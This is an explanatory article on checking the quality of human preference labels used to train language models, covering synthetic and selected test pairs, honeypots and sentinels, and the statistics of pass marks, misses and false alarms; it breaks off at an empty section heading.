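# Quality control in human preference annotation: test items with known answers and cross-checks between annotators

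## What preference annotation is and what a quality check must detect

Preference annotation means comparing two AI responses to the same prompt and recording which one is better. Companies that build language models buy these records, called preference labels, in large numbers from contractors and online crowd workers, and use them to train and evaluate models. Quality control means finding out which annotators label with care, usually without watching them work.

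MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons between pairs of responses. Four annotators label each pair, and each one either picks a response, marking the preference as slight or significant, or declares a tie. In one pair, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and discusses factors to consider, including style. The other is a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this pair among those on which annotators disagreed.

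Other projects use different answer formats. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training models from human feedback, describes an eight-point scale with no tie option, a five-point scale with one, and a simple thumbs up or down. He notes that almost everyone reduces the comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training.

The labels then reach the model by one of two routes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate model that gives every response a score, r, in such a way that the scores predict the labels. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

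P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A response that scores 2.2 points above its rival should therefore win about 90% of comparisons. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. With either method, each label pushes the model towards the response that the annotator marked, whether or not the annotator read it.

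### Why preference labels are hard to check

A supervisor can check whether a photograph labelled "dog" shows a dog by opening the file. Preference labels cannot be checked this way because developers use them, as Lambert puts it, precisely where there is no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Humans Help LLMs* that when an annotator picks the response most people would reject, nobody can be certain that the label is a mistake.

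Evaluating the trained model does not identify bad annotators either. Developers pool each annotator's labels with those of many others, often add AI-generated data, and then evaluate the model on dozens of metrics. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which noisy or flipped labels made the trained models markedly worse, but this harm appears only after training, in the combined result, and does not show which annotators caused it. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes collecting labels from ordinary users, describes the same two obstacles.

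Liu and colleagues cite several datasets with preference noise above 20%, but those rates probably include a good deal of honest disagreement, because error and disagreement look alike when there is no correct answer.

### How a label goes wrong

The simplest bad label is a random click. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who has worked for several AI companies says they "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly", or else pick the worst output on purpose. This account comes from one anonymous person, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Most random clicking need not involve ill will. Liu and colleagues expect it from ordinary people whom nobody monitors, because a random label saves effort.

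A fixed habit, such as always choosing the first response, takes just as little reading. Averaged over many people, the effect of position seems small:

- *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset from NVIDIA, reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response. Annotators may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses.
- *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time.
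- *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports no significant position preference among its human annotators.

These averages are poor evidence about individual annotators, though. Someone who always clicks the first response barely changes the average of a large group, and another annotator who always clicks the second cancels out even that effect.

Annotators who pick the longer response without reading either are harder to detect than those who always click on the first, because careful annotators often prefer the longer one too. Longer responses turn up too often among the chosen ones in preference datasets, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), and reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Some of this preference is judgement. The annotators in *Cheems* favoured the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter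 one when it was very large, which does not look like an automatic choice.

Some annotators read everything but apply the wrong standard. Instructions can run to many pages, and their key words can be interpreted in different ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and that each may apply their own reading consistently. Clear guidelines seem to help. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of safety behaviour in Meta's Llama 2 models, annotators disagreed on around 8% of one model's outputs before the team wrote guidelines and on around 3% afterwards. Those labels were safety categories, not preferences, and the annotators had presumably had more practice by the second period, which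 may explain some of the drop.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, and Liu and colleagues both describe fatigue as a cause of poor or varying labels. Fatigue is hard to measure because it comes and goes. A person may be careful in the morning and careless by late afternoon, and a weekly average hides that change.

More attention does not make up for a lack of expertise. In one pair from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one response offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics may find this convincing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists people's preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. Some evidence for this concern comes from *Human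 Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), which fitted a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the overall score annotators gave a response. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Annotators may have missed these errors, or noticed them and not minded much.

Finally, the annotator may hand the work to an AI tool. Cox reports that staffing firms have removed several contractors from OpenAI projects for this, and that such projects can include more than ten thousand people. According to internal documents, reviewers may not use AI-detection software because it is considered unreliable, so they look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work. The first two signs appear only in written work, such as a critique, so when an annotator only picks a preferred response, reviewers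 have just the choice and the time it took.

It is unclear how often preference annotators use language models to do their work. The best-known estimate is old and concerns a different task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers had used a language model to summarise abstracts. They doubted whether the figure applies to tasks less suited to language models. According to the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), countermeasures such as disabling copy-and-paste or showing the prompt as an image reduce this use but do not end it.

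Labels from an AI tool are often sensible, but they reflect the tool's biases. In *Cheems*, for example, GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever response came later. Because these labels are not random, a check designed to detect random labels will have trouble finding them.

### Disagreement between careful people

Unlike in all these cases, an annotator may read both responses, understand the instructions and simply prefer a different response from other annotators. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators preferred opposite responses, leaving out those where every preference was slight or a tie. Such pairs made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, a second dataset. Each pair had three to five annotators. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by apparent cause. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref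 and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth in each dataset involved a prompt with several possible readings. For example, one response to "pretend you are a postgresql server" was an introduction as a database server, and the other was a database command prompt awaiting input, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most come from individual taste rather than annotator error. This conclusion goes slightly beyond what their method can show. Three of the researchers assigned causes to 50 new examples from each dataset by looking at the responses, but a good reason to disagree about a pair does not prove that the people who labelled it had that reason. Someone clicking at random on the necklace pair could have produced the same label.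 The study does establish that a dissenting label alone is very weak evidence of carelessness.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which is variation caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, from signal, which is variation caused by people's beliefs and experience. A project should fix the sources of noise and keep the signal. The two are sometimes hard to separate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, notes that an unclear task can lead different groups of people to read the same text in different but systematic ways. A single label can then reflect both a fault in the instructions and a real difference between people. Some annotators also have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found contradictory ratings even among people who had passed attention checks.

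### A model of the annotator

To say how well a check works, one needs a description of what a careless annotator does. Liu and colleagues supply a simple one. Every pair has a preference probability, p, the share of careful annotators who would choose the first response. Every annotator has an attentiveness, η (the Greek letter eta), the share of items that they judge carefully. On those items they choose the first response with probability p. On the rest they flip a coin. Adding the two parts gives

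P(label = first) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

On a fairly clear pair, with p = 0.9, a fully careful annotator (η = 1) chooses the first response 90% of the time, a half-careful one (η = 0.5) 70%, and a random one (η = 0) 50%. So even the careful annotator gives the unpopular answer one time in ten, while the random one gives the popular answer half the time. On a closer pair, with p = 0.6, the rates are 60%, 55% and 50%. With p = 0.5, all three rates are 50%, so we can't learn anything about an annotator's attention from such pairs, however many we use.

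The model assumes that carelessness takes the form of a coin flip on the whole item. In a companion paper, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set beside it a version in which low attention shrinks the difference in reward that the annotator perceives between the two responses. Someone who skims would then still get the obvious pairs right and go wrong mainly on closer ones. The two versions give nearly the same numbers for close pairs and very different ones for clear pairs:

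| Preference probability (p) | Fully careful | Half-careful, coin-flip version | Half-careful, shrunken-difference version | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 74.5% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 55% | 55% | 50% |

*Share of labels that favour the first response, calculated from the two formulas with attentiveness 1, 0.5 and 0.*

Annotators who click through whole batches probably resemble the coin-flip version, and those who skim probably resemble the other. If many annotators skim, very obvious pairs will catch fewer skimmers than the simple formula predicts.

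Several of the faults described above fit neither version. Fatigue changes η during the day, while the model holds it constant. Attentiveness measures effort rather than quality of judgement, so an annotator who misread the instructions or lacks the expertise may have η = 1 but a different p from everyone else's. The same goes for one who pastes each pair into a chatbot. Someone who always clicks the first response matches the majority as often as a coin flip would if the order of responses is random, even though their choices follow a fixed rule. A saboteur is outside the scale from 0 to 1. On a pair with p = 0.9, someone who judges carefully and then reports the opposite chooses the first response 10% of the time, which corresponds to η = −1.

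### Misses and false alarms

A quality check can fail by passing a careless annotator (a miss) or by flagging a careful one (a false alarm). Both definitions depend on where we choose to draw the line between careful and careless. Liu and colleagues give the example of a company that wants annotators to judge 95% of items carefully and penalises those who fall below 80%. An annotator at 88% belongs to neither group, so neither passing nor flagging them is clearly wrong.

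Suppose a company flags everyone who chooses the second response on a single pair with p = 0.9. It flags 10% of the fully careful annotators, but misses half of the random ones and 70% of the half-careful ones. Making the rule stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company needs clearer pairs or more of them.

A miss leaves noise in the data, but after a false alarm a careful person may lose pay or work, and the company loses good labels. If the check tends to flag people with minority tastes, the remaining labels will also show more agreement than there is among the public.

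Companies can use three main kinds of check. Test pairs have an answer known in advance, and the company mixes them in with ordinary work to see whether the annotator gives that answer. Cross-checks compare the labels that different annotators, one of whom may be an expert, gave to the same pair. Repeat checks show annotators a pair they have already labelled, to see whether they choose the same response again.

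## Making test pairs with known answers

Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for a test pair in their paper on golden questions. Careful annotators must agree on its answer, or the company will flag people for differences in taste. It must also resemble the ordinary pairs around it, because annotators who recognise a test may answer it carefully and click through everything else.

Many ordinary pairs fail the first requirement. Liu and colleagues give an example of an uncertain pair in which the prompt asks for tips on attending a seminar. One response is a numbered list of seven tips, and the other gives much the same advice in a paragraph, so careful annotators could reasonably pick either.

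A company can get better test pairs by damaging a response on purpose to make a synthetic pair, or by searching its existing pairs for ones with an obvious winner.

### Damaging a response on purpose

Suppose the prompt is "Explain in no more than three sentences why we have leap years", and a model has answered:

> The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun, so a calendar of 365 days drifts against the seasons by about a day every four years. Adding a day to February every fourth year corrects most of this drift. Century years such as 1900 skip the extra day unless they are divisible by 400, as 2000 is.

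The company can spoil this answer in several ways:

- Insert an error or a contradiction. The last sentence becomes "Every year therefore has exactly 365 days", which contradicts the one before it.
- Truncate it, so that it stops after "Adding a day to February every".
- Substitute a response to another prompt, such as a fluent explanation of why the clocks go forward in spring.
- Break an explicit instruction. The response gives the same facts but takes eight sentences.

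A contradiction makes a good test of attention because an annotator needs no outside knowledge to find it. Factual errors are riskier because if the damaged response claims that 1900 was a leap year, many careful readers will not notice, and the company will flag them for not knowing a calendar rule. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests that even an error people notice may not determine which response they choose. An inserted error should therefore undermine the main point of the response and be one that ordinary readers can recognise.

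Annotators can spot a truncated response by glancing at its last line, so truncation catches people who click without looking but very few of those who skim. Truncation also shortens the response, so an annotator who always picks the longer one will pass. The company can prevent this by truncating a response that is long enough to remain the longer of the two after the cut.

A substituted response has nothing wrong with it in itself, so the annotator has to compare it with the prompt to find the error. The closer the two topics are, the harder the mismatch is to notice. If the prompt asks about leap years, an annotator who skims may well accept an answer about clock changes, because it shares some vocabulary with a correct answer, but would notice a pancake recipe immediately.

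A test pair in which one response breaks an instruction only works if annotators care about that instruction. If a prompt asks for three sentences, some careful annotators will still prefer a response with eight clear ones. Personal taste is much less likely to decide the choice if the prompt asks for a biscuit recipe for a child with a nut allergy and one of the recipes contains ground almonds.

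The company must also decide what to pair with the damaged response. The obvious choice is the undamaged original, because the two then match in style, tone and (except after truncation) roughly in length, so only the damage can explain a preference. But two such similar responses stand out when every other pair in the batch consists of separately written answers, and annotators will soon learn that nearly identical pairs are tests. The alternative is to take two separately written responses and damage the weaker one. This looks natural, but the damage must now outweigh anything an annotator likes about that response, so the company should use a more serious fault.

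### Honeypots and sentinels in other annotation tasks

Two published projects show how such items work, although neither collected preferences. In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (2023), Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read a text and mark which facts from a list it expresses. Each fact is a triplet, such as (Samsung Galaxy Xcover 3; manufacturer; Samsung Electronics). Every batch of ten texts contained one or two "honeypots", made by pairing the sentence from one randomly chosen sample with the triplets from another. The right answer for a honeypot was to mark nothing, and the researchers used workers' answers to these items to filter out unreliable workers.

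These honeypots were hard to spot, partly by accident. The samples came from an older dataset, REBEL, which contains genuine mismatches between facts and passages. One entry pairs the fact that the Cleveland Cavaliers play in the National Basketball Association with a passage about a college player's seasons at Pepperdine. A worker who had seen such entries would have little reason to suspect a honeypot.

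The answer key is a weaker part of the design because the correct answer is to mark nothing, so a worker who never ticked a box would pass every honeypot. The three workers who did each task agreed only modestly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Either the ordinary items were much harder than the honeypots, or some careless workers got through.

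Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, avoided this problem by using tests with opposite answers. Their dataset consists of computer-generated images that show familiar objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. Workers on Mechanical Turk answered two yes-or-no questions about each image: whether they could recognise, say, a chair, and whether the object could serve as one. After two practice images with the answers revealed, each worker labelled up to 20 images, including these "sentinels":

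- One positive sentinel shows the object in question, and several image-recognition models have classified it correctly. The worker must answer yes.
- One negative sentinel shows something else, such as a ladle when the question is about chairs. The worker must answer no.
- Two further images each appear twice, in random order, and the worker must give the same answer both times.

The researchers discarded a worker's responses if the worker failed any of these four sentinels. A worker who always gives the same answer would pass the repeated images but fail the negative sentinel if that answer is yes, or the positive one if it is no. If each sentinel depends on a single yes or no, a worker who flips a coin has a one-in-sixteen chance of passing all four.

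After this filtering, 679 workers had completed 1,540 tasks, with 91% agreement. That figure covers only the workers who passed, so we can't use it to measure how much the sentinels helped. Zhang and colleagues also built the dataset from images that several models had misclassified, but chose positive sentinels that several models had classified correctly, so a normal chair might well have stood out to a worker who had just seen a run of strange ones.

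Both ideas can be used in preference annotation. A mismatched honeypot is then a pair in which one response answers a different prompt. To vary the correct answer, the company puts the better response first in half of the test pairs and second in the other half, so that an annotator who always chooses the same position gets half of them wrong.

### Producing test pairs in bulk

Writing each test pair by hand is slow, and a small set becomes less useful as it is reused. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) review earlier research on test items and warn that items from a small pool recur and workers flag them. Liu and colleagues add that annotators can collude to defeat the checks, citing a 2018 study by Checco, Bates and Demartini of how such an attack works.

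In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed programmatic gold, a method that generates new test items from old ones. Staff audit already labelled items by hand and decide which alterations would turn an item into a new one with a known answer. A program then applies those alterations on a large scale. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that this can raise the proportion of test items, and so keep quality high, without raising costs.

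To make preference pairs, a company could start with a few hundred expert-approved responses and write a rule for each way of damaging them. One rule might cut the final third of a response, and another might replace the whole response with an approved one to a different prompt on the same topic. The second rule leaves no visible trace of editing because both responses in the pair are intact.

In programmatic gold, a faulty rule produces hundreds of faulty keys. For example, a rule might change one number in each response. Changing the dose in a response about a medicine creates a serious error, but changing a price in a list of typical hotel prices won't matter to anyone, so that pair has no clear answer. Staff should check a sample of every rule's output and, if they find bad keys, withdraw everything that rule produced.

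Experts can also supply answer keys after annotation has started. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a method by Hung and colleagues that selects the collected answers whose validation by an expert would do most to correct the results and expose faulty workers. Annotators could not have recognised these items as tests, because they were ordinary work at the time.

### Selecting real pairs by certainty

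Instead of damaging anything, Liu and colleagues look for test pairs among the pairs that the company already plans to send to annotators. A trained reward model scores both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into P̂, an estimate of the probability that people prefer the first. The certainty of the pair is

c = |P̂ − 1/2|

The company ranks all its pairs by c and keeps the top ones, with the higher-scoring response as the key. If one response leads by 0.4 points, its predicted chance of winning is 60%, and c is 0.10. With a lead of 9.2 points, the chance is 99.99% and c is just below 0.50. Because c rises with the lead, ranking by c gives the same order as ranking by the difference between the two scores.

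Liu and colleagues checked the confident predictions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model with 27 billion parameters, against the existing labels in six datasets. On most of the datasets, the model matched more than 90% of the labels for the 10% of pairs where its predictions were most confident. It matched a smaller share when they included less confident predictions. Two smaller reward models showed a similar pattern.

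Some of these labels did not come directly from people choosing between responses. The paper calls all six datasets human preference datasets, but GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so the result there shows one model agreeing with another. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and counted the safe one as preferred.

A 90% match also doesn't show how good the keys are. Under the coin-flip model of the annotator, every key could be right and the original annotators could have labelled a fifth of the items at random. It is equally possible that they were all careful and that one person in ten honestly prefers the other response, in which case the pairs would make mediocre tests. Liu and colleagues suggest using the reward model to find candidates and having human experts make the final selection, which seems wise.

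The pairs at the very top of the ranking may also be too easy. If annotators skim, as in the shrunken-difference version of the model, then on a pair with p = 0.9999 an annotator with an attentiveness of 0.5 still answers correctly 99% of the time, and one with 0.25 does so 91% of the time. Such a pair catches annotators who answer at random but few others. On a pair with p = 0.95, the annotator with an attentiveness of 0.5 is right only 81% of the time, but a fully careful annotator is wrong 5% of the time. A company worried about skimming should therefore take some of its test pairs from a little further down the ranking and accept that careful annotators will sometimes fail them.

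The need for test pairs with certain answers conflicts with the need for them to resemble ordinary work. Pairs chosen for certainty are necessarily clearer than ordinary ones, so they can match ordinary work in format and subject matter but not in difficulty.

### Real test pairs compared with instructed checks

Survey researchers often use a simpler test item, the instructed check, whose text tells the respondent which option to select. The correct answer is indisputable because it doesn't depend on preference. But the instruction makes the item easy to recognise, and an annotator who spots it can pass without reading either response.

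Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Ninety annotators each judged nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and were asked to select the safer response in each. Two of the nine pairs were test items. For 45 annotators, these were the two pairs in the dataset's test portion for which the Skywork model's predictions had the highest confidence. A second reward model, which its developers had trained on the same dataset, gave a probability above 0.9999 for both. The other 45 annotators saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt that identified the item as an attention check and specified which response to select.

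Everyone received £1, plus a bonus of £0.50 for getting both test items right. The task description said the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions. The researchers measured the quality of each annotator's work on the remaining seven items by counting how often the annotator chose the response that the dataset records as preferred.

| Test items | Annotators | Accuracy on the other seven items: passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven items: failed at least one | Gap |
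|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real test pairs | 45 | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 45 | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

*Results of the Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues.*

In both conditions, annotators who passed did better on the other items than those who failed, and the gap was wider with real test pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that real test pairs better distinguish high-quality annotators.

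This result is plausible in its direction, but it could easily be chance. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, which is about 0.3 of a question out of seven. Each group of 45 splits into those who passed and those who failed, so each average comes from few people. Even if both groups had split evenly and the seven answers were independent, the difference between the gaps would have a standard error of about 5.4 points. An uneven split would make the standard error larger.

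One of the instructed checks also conflicted with the general instructions. In its prompt, a user asks how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad. The first response advises against it, and the second recommends posting hurtful comments. The added sentence tells annotators to select the second response, while the general instructions tell them to select the safer one. Annotators who followed the general instructions failed the check. If some of them were careful, they raised the failing group's average accuracy and made instructed checks look less useful than they are. As printed in the paper, both checks require the second response, so an annotator who always selected the second would have passed.

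The seven other items were also easy, because the researchers had kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore measures how well performance on two very clear pairs predicts performance on seven fairly clear ones, not on the close calls that make up much of ordinary preference work. A few of the seven are less clear than a probability above 0.9 suggests. For example, one prompt asks how to shame a political opponent during a debate, and both responses offer suggestions.

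It is also hard to tell whether the real test pairs made annotators more careful or only identified those who already were. Liu and colleagues say that the wider gap suggests a stronger influence on behaviour. Annotators who couldn't recognise the test had a reason to read everything, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Harris in which bonuses tied to test questions improved accuracy. But the gap would look the same if the test had changed nobody's behaviour and had only separated careful annotators from careless ones. A third explanation is that the real test pairs and the other seven items call for the same judgement about safety, so an annotator with an unusual idea of what is safe would do badly on both, however much attention they paid. To separate selection from incentive, the experiment would have needed another group who saw the same pairs with no bonus at stake.

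A failed test pair can be a false alarm. Annotators who failed a real test pair still answered 81.1% of the other items correctly, or about 5.7 out of seven. If those items had only one reasonable answer, this group's average attentiveness under the coin-flip model would be 0.62, compared with 0.84 for those who passed. A company that threw out all the work of those who failed after two questions would therefore lose many correct labels.

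The experiment did not include synthetic test pairs, so the choice between synthetic and selected pairs rests on reasoning. With synthetic pairs, the company knows exactly what is wrong with the worse response and can test for a particular kind of carelessness, such as not reading the prompt. Selected pairs look more natural, but they reflect which comparisons are easy for the reward model. A mixture is probably safest, since an annotator who learns to recognise one kind will still be tested by the other.

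### How test pairs fail

Wrong keys hurt careful annotators most, because reading the pair closely leads them to the answer the key marks as wrong. A key can be wrong even when the damage is real, because the undamaged response may contain an unnoticed error, or the damage may have removed a passage that was better left out. To catch wrong keys, several experts label the pair without seeing the key or one another's answers, and the company keeps the pair only if they all match the key. If experts choose as other careful annotators would, a panel of three will unanimously approve 97% of pairs on which a careful annotator has a 99% chance of matching the key. It will also approve 73% of pairs where that chance is 90% and 22% where it is 60%, so a small panel lets through a fair number of doubtful pairs.

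A pilot with more people filters pairs better. Suppose 20 annotators whose work the company already trusts label each candidate pair, and the company drops any pair on which more than one of them contradicts the key. It will keep 94% of the pairs with p = 0.98, 39% of those with p = 0.9 and only 7% of those with p = 0.8. The pilot also catches pairs that are clear only to experts, which experts cannot spot themselves. Its participants should therefore have the same background as the annotators the company intends to test.

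The same pilot can reveal test pairs that are easy to recognize. After finishing a batch that mixes test pairs with ordinary ones, the participants try to identify the tests. If they do better than chance, they can usually explain how they recognized them, for example by responses that broke off mid-sentence or by unusually short prompts. Some companies also use test items for training and show annotators the correct answer afterwards, a practice that Hettiachchi and colleagues call visible gold. Annotators who have seen the answer to a pair can pass it from memory, so these companies need a separate set of pairs for hidden tests.

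Other test pairs look natural but can be answered with a shortcut. If the better response is usually the longer one, an annotator who always picks the longer one passes without reading. The company should use equal numbers of pairs in which the better response is first and longer, first and shorter, second and longer, and second and shorter. An annotator who always chooses the first response, or always chooses the longer one, then scores 50%. Some evidence from another task supports balancing the answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that when Le and colleagues had workers judge the relevance of search results, test items with an even distribution of answers produced the most precise labels.

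A short program can find simple shortcuts by applying rules such as "choose the longer response" or "choose the one with more headings" to the whole set of test pairs and reporting any that score well above 50%. People can look for subtler shortcuts by judging the pairs without seeing the prompt. If they still find the right answer, the pair does not test whether annotators read the prompt. Some shortcuts have nothing to do with length or position. In both of the Prolific experiment's real test pairs, for example, the safer response opens by rejecting what the user wants to do, so an annotator could pass by glancing at the first line of each response.

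A reward model can build shortcuts like these into the answer key. If it has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, the pairs it is most certain about will include many with one long and one short response, and in some of them the short one will be better. Comparing the model's choices with human labels will not reliably expose the problem, because the model learned its bias from such labels. A second reward model trained on similar data doesn't help much either. Blind expert review does help, provided that the experts have time to check the content of each response and don't share the model's bias toward length. The company can also separate the pairs in which the model scores the shorter response higher from those in which it scores the longer one higher, rank each group by the model's certainty, and take the same number from the top of each, instead of taking the most certain pairs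 overall.

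## Deciding how many test pairs to use and where to set the pass mark

Suppose every annotator judges ten test pairs, mixed into a batch of ordinary work, and passes with eight or more right answers. Suppose also that a fully careful annotator matches the key on 95% of these pairs. Under the coin-flip model, a half-careful annotator is then right 72.5% of the time and a random clicker 50%. If the answers are independent of one another, the binomial distribution gives the chance of getting exactly k of n pairs right:

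P(k right) = C(n, k) × sᵏ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here s is the annotator's chance of being right on a single pair, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. For a random clicker, all 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers on ten pairs are equally likely, and 56 of them contain at least eight right answers, so the clicker passes 5.5% of the time. A fully careful annotator fails about 1.2% of the time. But a half-careful annotator, who guesses on half of the pairs, passes 45% of the time.

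| Test pairs | Pass mark | Random clicker passes | Half-careful annotator passes | Careful annotator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 71% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 45% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 19% | 8.6% |
| 30 | 24 | 0.07% | 24% | 0.06% |
| 30 | 25 | 0.02% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 26 | under 0.01% | 5.6% | 1.6% |

*Misses and false alarms, calculated from the binomial formula for annotators who are right 50%, 72.5% and 95% of the time.*

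With ten pairs, a stricter pass mark catches more half-careful annotators but also fails many more careful ones. Thirty pairs ease this trade-off. A pass mark of 26 out of 30 fails about the same share of careful annotators as eight out of ten, but only 5.6% of half-careful annotators pass instead of 45%. Keeping the same proportion, 24 out of 30, would mainly reduce the number of careful annotators who fail, and a quarter of the half-careful ones would still pass.

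Pass marks in practice can be quite lenient. *Quality Control Features*, the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, gives sample settings under which each annotator is evaluated after ten test items and needs 70% accuracy to pass. If each item is a choice between two responses, an annotator who clicks at random passes about one time in six (first row of the table). These settings are only an illustration, and a guesser is much less likely to reach 70% when each item has five possible answers.

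These figures assume that careful annotators match the key 95% of the time. If they match it only 90% of the time, 7% of them fail the ten-pair test instead of 1.2%, so a company should measure this rate in a pilot before it fixes the pass mark. The figures also assume that careless annotators guess at random. Under the shrunken-difference model, a half-careful skimmer, who is right on 81% of such pairs, passes the ten-pair test 72% of the time and the 30-pair test, with a pass mark of 26, 32% of the time.

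### How many of the flagged annotators are careless

The share of flagged annotators who are careless also depends on how common careless annotators are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators are half-careful and the rest are fully careful. The ten-pair test with a pass mark of eight flags about 55 of the 100 and about ten of the 900, so about 84% of those it flags are half-careful. If only 20 of the 1,000 are half-careful, the same test flags about 11 of them and about 11 careful annotators, and the share drops to about 49%.

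More pairs don't necessarily fix this. With a pass mark of 26 out of 30, the shares are 87% and 55%, hardly better than before, because the longer test catches more half-careful annotators without sparing more careful ones. Lowering the pass mark to 25 raises the shares to 97% and 84%. Where careless annotators are rare, a company should therefore choose the pass mark mainly to keep false alarms down.

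A company can estimate how rare half-careful annotators are from the failure rate. If 3% of its annotators fail the ten-pair test and everyone is either fully careful or half-careful, then about 3.4% are half-careful, and they make up about 63% of those who failed. Real annotators do not fall neatly into two types, but this rough estimate is better than treating every failure as proof of carelessness.

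False alarms also accumulate when a company repeats the test. A careful annotator with a 1.2% chance of failing each batch has about a 21% chance of failing at least one of 20 batches. Rules that count failures without dividing by the number of tests are even worse. Potato's sample settings insert an attention check every ten items and block an annotator after five failures. A careful annotator who gets 5% of the checks wrong would, on average, reach the fifth failure after 100 checks, or about 1,000 items. Potato's example uses instructed checks, which careful people should fail less often, but the same rule applied to preference test pairs would eventually block almost everyone. A company can avoid this by counting only recent tests, such as the last 30, and requiring a second failure on fresh pairs before flagging anyone.

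### Estimating attentiveness instead of setting a pass mark

A pass mark treats 25 right answers and 30 right answers as the same result. A company can instead estimate the annotator's attentiveness by turning the coin-flip formula round:

η = (share right − 1/2) / (p − 1/2)

With p = 0.95, an annotator who gets 80% of the test pairs right has an estimated attentiveness of 0.67. How much this estimate is worth depends on the number of pairs. An exact 95% confidence interval for the annotator's true rate of right answers, converted in the same way, gives the following ranges:

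- With 8 right out of 10, attentiveness could be anything from 0 to 1.
- With 24 right out of 30, it lies between about 0.25 and 0.94.
- With 80 right out of 100, it lies between about 0.46 and 0.83.

An annotator who passes with exactly eight out of ten could have been completely careless or completely careful. The confidence interval around the score shows this uncertainty and lets the company sort annotators into three groups instead of two: those whose whole interval lies above the accuracy the company wants, those whose whole interval lies below it, and those whose interval includes it, who need more test pairs.

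Telling apart annotators who take similar care requires many test pairs. The company in the earlier example wants annotators to judge 95% of items carefully and penalises those below 80%. On test pairs with p = 0.95, annotators at these two levels are right 92.75% and 86% of the time. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the company would need about 220 test pairs per person. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, which is enough to find annotators who guess on half of their items but not those who guess on one in five.

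Extra pairs may help less than the binomial formula suggests, because the formula treats attentiveness as fixed. In the model of Liu and colleagues, annotators who receive a bonus for passing put in less effort when the test is longer, because they know that good work is less likely to fail by bad luck. Their effort falls to just above the level that the pass mark requires. If effort stayed constant, the uncertainty in the result would shrink exponentially with the number of test pairs, n. Because effort adapts, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 pairs to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. The model assumes that annotators calculate their best response to the contract, and few real ones will do so exactly. Still, it suggests that annotators will aim for a pass mark they know, so a company should set it close to the quality it wants rather than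 at the minimum it would accept.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

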